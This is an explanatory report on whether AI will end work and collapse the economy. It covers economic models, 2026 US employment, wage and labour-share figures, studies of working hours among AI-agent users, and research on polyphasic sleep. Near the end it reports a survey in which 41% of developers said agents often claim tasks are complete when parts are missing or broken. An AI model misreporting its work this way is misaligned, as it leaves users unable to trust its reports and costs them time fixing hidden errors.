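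This version leaves out investment, the most obvious use for the owners' savings. When Imas added it, investment had to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump. If interest rates could not fall far enough to bring that about, output dropped by nearly two-thirds, to about 37, which would count as a "collapse".

Imas nevertheless answered the question in his title with "Probably not". For the answer to be yes, the labour share would have to fall very far and baseline spending would have to stay low. Doubling that spending would be enough to keep output at 100. Like Altman in July, he argued that people keep finding new things to want and that the desire for status is especially hard to satisfy. He also thought governments would probably step in first, and he favoured a public wealth fund whose shares people could not sell. He cautioned that he is not a macroeconomist, though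 specialists have since reached similar results.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), published in the same month as the X post, shows why companies might cause a slump that none of them wants. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its own costs, but those workers were also other companies' customers. If every company does the same, all of them can end up with lower sales and profits. Unless the central bank responds, output falls and unemployment rises even though productivity is higher.

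If the central bank cuts interest rates enough, the same technology produces a boom. Fornaro and Wolf found two problems with relying on rate cuts. Early on, automation reduces the demand for workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so inflation has to rise instead. Later, workers' spending may be so weak that the bank would need interest rates below zero. Subsidies for employing people would help with both problems. The two economists did not consider a slump the most likely outcome, and concluded that policy may determine whether there is a slump or a boom.

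The economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas described a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers save for retirement out of their wages. When software that lasts for years takes over coding work, wages fall, the young save less and the country builds fewer machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, with wages down by a quarter. When people in the simulation save more, they end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so even in the bad case the decline would be slow and governments would have time to notice it.

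### What economists said in 2026

Few economists expect output to fall. Imas looked at growth forecasts that the economist Tom Cunningham had gathered. Every forecast was positive, though economists were more cautious than technologists. In a survey by Kevin Bryan and other economists, both groups expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 but to add only two or three percentage points to growth. The technologists were slightly more worried about unemployment. This agreement is modest evidence about AGI, because AGI may arrive after 2030 and the forecasters have never seen anything like it.

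On 13 July 2026, leading economists published an open letter, "We Must Act Now". According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised the letter, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed it. The Decoder listed among them Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, who often disagree about economic policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed at publication and that the number was approaching 2,000 two days later.

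In the four-sentence letter, the signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. The Associated Press (2026) quotes them naming "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and "major gains in living standards" as an opportunity. They wanted institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people, which makes sense only if people will still have work to do. The letter therefore supports neither half of the first line, though it suggests that the fear behind that line is reasonable.

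The signatories also admitted how little they know. "We are driving in the fog," Korinek said (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Their employers benefit when people believe that AI will be enormously powerful, but that cannot explain why so many academics with no such interest also signed.

### When the first line would be true

For nobody to work, machines would have to do every job for less than any person would accept, including checking the machines and keeping other people company. Customers would also have to not mind whether a human was involved, and the law would have to reserve no jobs for people. In Restrepo's model wages never reach zero, but a positive wage might not pay for food and housing if machines had driven up the price of land and energy. People might also stop working because they had become rich enough not to need a wage. Even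 then, some would probably keep working for pleasure or status, so it is very unlikely that literally "no one" would work.

The economy would collapse through lack of demand only if the owners of the machines received nearly all income, left a large part of it unspent, and found nothing worth investing in even at the lowest possible interest rates. The government would also have to let this continue. Even then, people would have less than before AGI only if the fall were very large. In the worked example, a 90% drop would return output to its pre-AGI level.

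The two halves of the line are hard to combine. People who stop working because they receive a generous share of what machines produce can still buy goods, so demand holds up. If they stop because nobody will hire them and they receive nothing, demand may fail, but only if the machines' owners also refuse to spend. The end of work would most directly ruin the economy if people stopped while others still depended on their labour, but in that case the machines would not yet be able to replace them.

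A person with no wage and no shares might still say that the economy had collapsed, even as output doubled every four years. By that standard, the first line needs much weaker assumptions, namely that wages fall below what people need to live on and that the owners keep the gains. Korinek and Suh's simulations show how wages could fall that far, and the division of the gains would be a political decision.

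## Employment and income figures to late 2026

By early December 2026, seven months after the X post, nothing like what its first line describes had happened in the United States. About 163.6 million Americans had a job in October, unemployment was 4.0% in November, and output was growing quickly. But employers were hiring very slowly, young people were losing ground in jobs that AI can partly do, and workers' share of national income was falling.

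These figures can test the "near-term projection" that AI Domain News read into the post, but they cannot refute the first line, which is about the world after AGI. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and plunge soon afterwards, so a healthy labour market could come just before a collapse in pay. Bad figures would not have confirmed the first line either, since recessions also happen without AI.

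### Hiring and unemployment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its estimates of job growth to 3,000 for September and 144,000 for October, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September to November.

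The November loss is too small to mean much by itself, and employment may even have risen slightly. The government's payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and public agencies, and a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% in November only because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the year the workforce shrank by a million. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so if everyone stopped working and looking, nobody would be counted as unemployed. The share of people aged 16 and over who have a job is a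 better test of the first line. It was 59.3% in both October and November and had barely moved since January.

The shrinking workforce has causes unrelated to AI. In the August article *US likely added nearly 100,000 jobs in July*, Wiseman (2026) pointed to President Trump's immigration crackdown and the retirement of baby boomers. With fewer people competing for work, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. It needed 155,000 a month in 2023 and 2024, but a Federal Reserve study cited by Wiseman suggests the number has since dropped to nearly zero.

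Economists disagreed about the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a market in which employers hire and fire few people. Both may be right, Weinberg about people with jobs and Long about people looking for them. New claims for unemployment benefits fell in one week of July to their lowest level in more than 50 years, so people with jobs were unusually secure. But in October, more than a quarter of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

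AI may be one reason for the slow hiring, but there are others. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak month to high interest rates and inflation. Unemployment is far below the 10.2% that Citrini imagined for June 2028.

### Yale's measure of the mix of occupations

Unemployment can stay low while AI pushes people out of some occupations and into others. The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for such movement with a dissimilarity index, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reported. An index of this kind compares each occupation's share of all workers at two dates, adds up the differences without regard to sign, and halves the total:

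D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

Suppose that 50 of every 100 workers are clerks, 30 are nurses and 20 are drivers. A few years later, there are 40 clerks, 38 nurses and 22 drivers. The differences are 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 20. This total is halved because each worker who changes occupation is counted twice, once in the occupation they leave and once in the one they join. The index is therefore 10%, which means that 10 of the 100 workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

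The lab's first study covered the 33 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, one of the researchers explained that they had found a broadly stable labour market, not the loss of workers in the most exposed occupations that would be expected if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used.

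Later updates reached much the same conclusion. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported that by mid-2026 AI had changed the content of jobs more than it had eliminated them. The mix of occupations was shifting somewhat faster than it did after computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though along a similar path. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the lab's 14 October update again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

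The index would be zero if every occupation lost half its workers, because each occupation's share of employment would stay the same. It can therefore show the end of work only if some occupations decline before others. It also doesn't account for workers' ages. An employer who keeps ten experienced programmers but stops hiring graduates hardly changes the mix of occupations, but makes it much harder for graduates to find work.

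### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of harm to young people comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that could be followed from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

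Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, but there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown like the others. That shortfall of 21 out of 110, or 19%, is the study's headline figure. Roughly half of it is growth that did not happen rather than jobs that were lost. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

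Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the three economists found no widespread job loss. Most of the gap for young workers came from reduced hiring. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

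One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, and some other explanations fit it poorly. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, perhaps because its sample contains too many large firms. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

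*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, Warren and a co-author, provides a second test by looking at new graduates. It measures each subject's exposure to AI by which occupations its graduates usually entered and how exposed those occupations were. It uses job patterns from before AI spread, so the technology's later effects could not change which subjects counted as exposed. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because some moved into lower-paying industries.

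*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but there was still no significant increase. These results need not conflict with the Census paper. Fairlie and Wu mainly compared recent graduates as a whole with other groups, while the declines in the Census paper are for the most exposed graduates and include lower earnings. For example, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, but probably earns less than they had hoped.

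*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on office workers of all ages. The researchers estimate that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing at their 2005–2019 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the old growth rate would have continued.

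Altman said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. The evidence supports him on the overall scale of job losses, but it is less reassuring for young people looking for their first job.

### AI washing

Companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". Suppose a software company hired too many people in 2021 and its sales have since slowed. Investors may worry if its managers say they are dismissing 500 people because of weak sales, but the same dismissals look like progress if the managers say AI now does the work. A company that sells AI has a further reason to make this claim, because it advertises the company's product.

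Outsiders can rarely check a company's claim that AI caused its layoffs, since they would need to know whether AI has taken over the tasks of the people who left. A company might also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs even though it has not replaced anyone. Some employers may hide the role of AI to avoid angering the public or their remaining staff, so a count of layoffs blamed on AI could be too low as well as too high.

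Layoff announcements would be weak evidence even if every company were honest. An announced layoff is a plan that may take years and may include jobs abroad or posts that are already empty. It also leaves out hiring by the same company or others. Most importantly, the studies of young workers and of white-collar jobs both found that the change comes mainly from reduced hiring, which companies don't announce.

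Surveys of workers do not rely directly on companies' accounts, which their motives can distort. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% reported a promotion related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of everyone in work would be nearly five million people. But workers often know only the reason their employer gave them, so AI washing can distort their answers too. The job-loss figure also leaves out graduates who never got a first job.

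### Growth with a falling labour share

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Output therefore rose by about 1.1% over the three months. Business investment, driven by construction of data centres and other AI infrastructure, contributed to the growth, as did consumer spending. An economic collapse caused by lack of demand would require both to be weak.

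Workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned in producing the country's output), International Business Times reported in December in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. If the share stays there, 2026 will be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

Workers' total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If national income grows from 100 to 104 while the labour share drops from 50.5% to 49.5%, total pay rises from 50.5 to about 51.5. In a collapse, national income itself would shrink.

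Many workers may still feel poorer, because average hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%. An hour's pay therefore bought roughly 0.7% less than a year before. This loss is very small compared with the fall of almost two-thirds in Korinek and Suh's simulated wage collapse.

In economic models, the labour share falls as machines take over tasks, but it can also fall for other reasons. When prices rise faster than wages, companies collect more for each sale until pay catches up. Slow hiring, whatever its cause, weakens workers' bargaining power. As the former White House adviser Gene Sperling argued in an essay that Irwin and Brown quoted, people with several job offers can demand better pay. The AI boom may also lower the share without replacing any workers, by raising the profits of companies that make chips and run data centres. A rise in self-employment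 would lower it too, because the figure counts only employees' pay.

The productivity figures give little support to the idea that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. If it were, companies would be producing much more per hour of human work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November productivity release, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

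There is some direct evidence that AI is holding down pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment, and the lowest earners lost most. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found almost the reverse, with a change in the number of young workers but not in base pay. The two studies cover different workers and periods, so both could be right. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, put the lost income at $28 billion a year or more. $28 billion is about 0.1% of an economy of over $30 trillion, which is too little to explain much of the fall in the labour share.

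## Working hours and sleep among people who use AI agents

Employment figures don't show how long people work or when they stop for the night. The second line of the X post, whether or not it is a joke, depends on the idea that a better tool makes its user work more. Researchers have good evidence that people who use AI get more done in a day. The evidence that they work longer hours is mixed, and the evidence that they lose sleep comes mostly from a small survey and a few developers' stories.

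### Eight months at a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They described their findings in a Harvard Business Review article, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. They spent two days a week at the company, followed its internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

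Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and spread their work over more of the day. Product managers and designers began writing code, which engineers spent time correcting. People prompted AI at lunch, in meetings and in the evening. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could keep working while they were away. This rarely felt like extra work at the time, but some employees later noticed that their breaks no longer left them rested. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you just work the same amount or even more."

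The study describes well how work spreads into breaks and evenings. It is weaker evidence of how much time this adds, because the article reports no hours and no comparison with similar people who did not use AI. The study also covers only one technology company, which can't represent other workplaces.

### Why a faster tool can lead to more work

A freelance programmer who earns $200 for a four-hour task gives up $50 for each hour she takes off. If an agent cuts the task to one hour, she gives up $200 for each hour off, so she has a stronger reason to keep working. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she can also earn in two hours what used to take her eight, and she may prefer to spend the rest of the day with her family. This is the income effect. Theory alone cannot predict which effect will be stronger.

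The effect on working hours also depends on who keeps the gain from using agents. If every freelancer gets the same agent and competition pushes the price of a task down to $50, each has to work as long as before for the same income. An employee on a fixed salary loses no pay by resting, so the employer bears the cost of an idle hour and may ask for more work.

A faster tool also leads people to start more work, as MindStudio argued. In a survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 44 people described work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. Only one said the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI can do, ran into a related problem when it tried to test developers with and without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours, because he might have to spend 20 hours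 on them without it.

People who use agents also lose some of the agents' working time when they rest. An agent that can work for two hours after each instruction will do two hours of work during an eight-hour night and then sit idle for six. If its user wakes up once to give it another task, it will do four hours of work. The temptation to wake up is therefore strongest when agents are good enough to be useful but still need a person every few hours. An agent that could work all night by itself would let its user sleep, so better agents could remove the second line's reason for short naps.

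Usage limits, such as Claude's five-hour windows, can give people another reason to get up at night. But most Claude subscribers also have a weekly allowance, as Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* explains, so waking for a new window helps only if they have not used up that allowance.

OpenAI suspended its five-hour limit on Codex for Plus subscribers for several weeks and then restored it, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. The more expensive Pro plans have only a weekly allowance, according to an OpenAI help page, so their users have no five-hour reset to set an alarm for. The speaker in the second line gives only the quality of the model as a reason and does not mention limits.

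### Time diaries and official records

The strongest evidence for longer hours comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record one day in 15-minute steps. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 124,000 of these diaries from 2004 to 2023, excluding the technology sector. It estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working hours rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The extra time came mainly from leisure away from screens, such as socialising and relaxing.

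An increase of 3.75 hours is more than 9% of a 40-hour week, which is surprisingly large for a tool that was only a year old when the data ended. The diaries don't record whether a person used AI, so the increase may have come from something else that changed in those occupations in 2023. The study also can't show whether people slept less, because the economists set aside a fixed seven hours a day for sleeping, eating and other basic needs.

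In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no such increase in Denmark. They linked surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they ruled out any effect on recorded hours larger than 2%, or about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that the surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations.

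Futurism reported that over 80% of the Danish workers said they used the time AI saved them for more work, while fewer than 10% took it as time off. The income effect therefore looks weak, at least for small savings of time. But their hours may not have changed, because people can do more work in the same working day.

The American and Danish results may both be right. Official records could miss an unpaid half-hour of prompting after dinner that a diary would include. Jiang and colleagues found the most extra hours where workers had little bargaining power, and Danish workers, most of whom belong to unions, have more bargaining power than most Americans. Both studies cover a period when people mainly used chatbots, so neither can establish how agents affect working hours.

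### Developers' working days

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes data on people who use AI agents. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for merging into a shared program.

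Developers went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Over the same period, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity far outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. After developers adopted AI, the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

These figures exaggerate the change in hours. Every additional pull request leaves a timestamp, so a developer who always stayed until seven but now submits something at 6:55 will appear to be working later. Extra days explain at most a fifth of the growth in pull requests, as developers mostly got more done per day. The company put no limit on their AI use, so five-hour resets can't explain the extra activity at night.

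Multitudes, a company that sells tools for measuring engineers' work, found a 19.6% rise in code saved outside normal hours among more than 500 developers, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Merged pull requests rose by 27.2%. If the total number of code saves rose by about as much, the share made outside normal hours fell slightly. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of code changes involving AI fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other changes, with no consistent difference at weekends.

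LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) reports that 45% of developers surveyed said they were working more hours than a year earlier, up from 38% in the 2025 survey. Among the most senior engineers, the figure rose from 28% to 53%. The figures do not measure how many hours people added, and AI is only one possible cause. Layoffs, for example, can leave the remaining staff with more to do.

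Other developers say that agents have made their work easier. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers reported that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents made coding more enjoyable. But in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical users reported that agents lowered their mental load, while 31% reported that agents raised it. Even when an agent makes each task easier, its user can take on so many more tasks that the day is as full as before.

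Data from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, suggest something similar for office workers. The company found that among 10,584 people, time spent on email rose by 104% and on chat by 145% in the 180 days after they adopted AI, compared with the 180 days before. Yet TechIntelPro reported that the average working day across ActivTrak's data fell by nine minutes, to 8 hours 44 minutes. ActivTrak also found that weekend work rose by more than 40%, so some of that time may have moved to the weekend.

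Some evidence suggests that people use AI to take breaks. In a survey by Zoom, which sells video calls and AI tools for meetings, 70% of workers said AI was helping them step away from their screens, Fortune (2026) reported. Remote workers used the time to exercise or run errands. A proper lunch break is a gain in leisure, but a much smaller one than a shorter working week.

### Choice and pressure from employers

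Records of late-night activity look the same whether a developer is enjoying a project or afraid of losing a job. The difference matters for the second line of the post, whose speaker does not mention an employer and works more because the tool is so good.

People at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied began doing more on their own initiative. But Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business that extra effort can gradually become "standard performance". If one designer delivers working code with every design, a manager may soon expect it from every designer. A designer who then works late to keep up has less choice about those hours than the first one had.

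Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, gave more weight to pressure. Her company's interviews suggested that developers worked longer because they felt they had to produce more, although its data do not prove that AI was the cause. At He and colleagues' company, senior leaders set the target. Jiang and colleagues found that employee-monitoring software mattered too. When people began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, hours rose more in remote-capable occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

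Some developers work late even though they neither want to nor have to. In a survey of 305 developers who use AI coding tools at least weekly, the company Coddy Tech found that 43% kept coding after hours even when they had meant to stop, and 32% had put off sleep to continue (Spektor, 2026). The programmer and blogger Steve Yegge told LeadDev that prompting an AI brings unpredictable rewards, like gambling in a casino. If he is right, this would explain why people keep going after the extra work stops being worth it to them.

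Tangermann reported that Altman's July forecast of busier lives included the claim that people would complain but "secretly we're going to be happy". Ye observed something closer to the reverse, with employees enjoying their moments with AI but some feeling stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

### Developers who sleep around their agents

Matt Wiese, the developer who napped between Claude's five-hour windows, described his experiment in August 2025, more than eight months before the X post. He borrowed the idea from solo sailors, who sleep for less than half an hour at a time near busy shipping lanes. According to ITC.ua, he joked that he was now "shipping features like a cracked ninja" and claimed a tenfold gain in productivity, but the lost sleep kept him from recommending the method.

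Wes McKinney used to sleep seven or eight hours a night, but coding agents cut that by about two hours. Generative AI for Curious People quotes him on lying awake at 5:07 in the morning with ideas for his agents, then getting up to start work. Another developer, Dev Shah, posted in April 2026 that he was living on "agentphasic sleep" and rested only when Claude Code and Codex reached their limits.

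A sceptic on the forum Hacker News suspected that people who report ten times the results are "putting in 10x the time". The commenter had a point, because a developer who gives up sleep to work with an agent can easily credit the agent with what the extra hours produced. The tenfold figure cannot be literally true for anyone who already worked eight hours a day, since working all 24 would only triple their hours.

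These stories don't show how common the habit is, because developers who use an agent all day and sleep normally have nothing unusual to post about.

On 9 May 2026, thirteen days after the April post, Altman wrote on X about leaving Codex to work while he played with his child. He had free time because the agent could work alone, whereas the second line of the April post describes users losing sleep because of the agent's quality. Like the developers' stories, this is one person's account, and it also makes Codex look good.

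### Research on polyphasic sleep

People who recommend polyphasic sleep usually want to sleep less in total. The most extreme well-known schedule, Uberman, is six 20-minute naps spaced evenly over 24 hours. The Everyman schedule has three hours of sleep at night and three 20-minute naps. Someone who switched from eight hours of sleep a day to Uberman would gain six waking hours, if they could keep it up.

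A panel of the National Sleep Foundation, an American nonprofit, reviewed the research on polyphasic sleep in *Adverse impact of polyphasic sleep patterns in humans* (Weaver, Sletten and colleagues, 2021). The panel searched more than 40,000 publications, identified 22 relevant papers and found no evidence of a benefit in them. Polyphasic schedules were associated with worse mood, slower reactions and poorer memory, and the panel advised against them. It did not count an afternoon nap after a normal night's sleep as polyphasic sleep, because such a nap adds sleep instead of replacing it.

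Splitting sleep into short periods can reduce the total, even when the time in bed stays the same. In a 1974 experiment that the panel reviewed, seven adults could sleep for one hour in every three, or eight hours a day. They slept for only 56% of that time, or about four and a half hours, compared with 90%, or just over seven hours, on a normal schedule. One reason is the body clock, which makes people sleepiest shortly before dawn and most alert shortly before dusk. Someone who tries to nap at six in the evening may therefore be awake for most of that time.

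*Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* (Koa and Lo, 2026) tested the Uberman schedule directly. In the study, 21 young adults took six 20-minute naps and another 19 had a single two-hour sleep. The nappers slept 22 minutes less in total, got less deep sleep and reacted more slowly in the morning than the single-sleep group. Both groups were sleepier and less alert than well-rested people. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and mental arithmetic.

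The comparison has weaknesses. Rosenblum and Dresler (2026) pointed out in *Cheating hypnos* that the nappers had had only half of their sleep by the morning test. The experiment also lasted just 24 hours, too short for anyone to adapt. In their earlier study, nine of ten motivated volunteers gave up Uberman within three weeks because of its effects on their social lives and wellbeing. The tenth lasted five weeks with surprisingly little mental impairment, but his body released almost no growth hormone. Rosenblum and Dresler fear that a long-term lack of deep sleep could also weaken the immune system and increase the risk of brain disease, though nobody has followed enough people for long enough to test this.

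Some evidence supports milder schedules. Koa and Lo's research group compared teenagers who were all short of sleep. Those who had five hours at night and a 90-minute afternoon nap performed better than those who had six and a half hours in one stretch, but both groups did worse than teenagers who could sleep for nine hours. Sailors in long ocean races who slept in short stretches also tended to finish ahead of others, but this may be because they spent more time awake and steering.

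People who cut sleep to supervise coding agents lose some of the alertness the job requires. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said agents often reported a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken. Tired developers are more likely to miss such mistakes and may then spend some of their extra waking hours fixing them.
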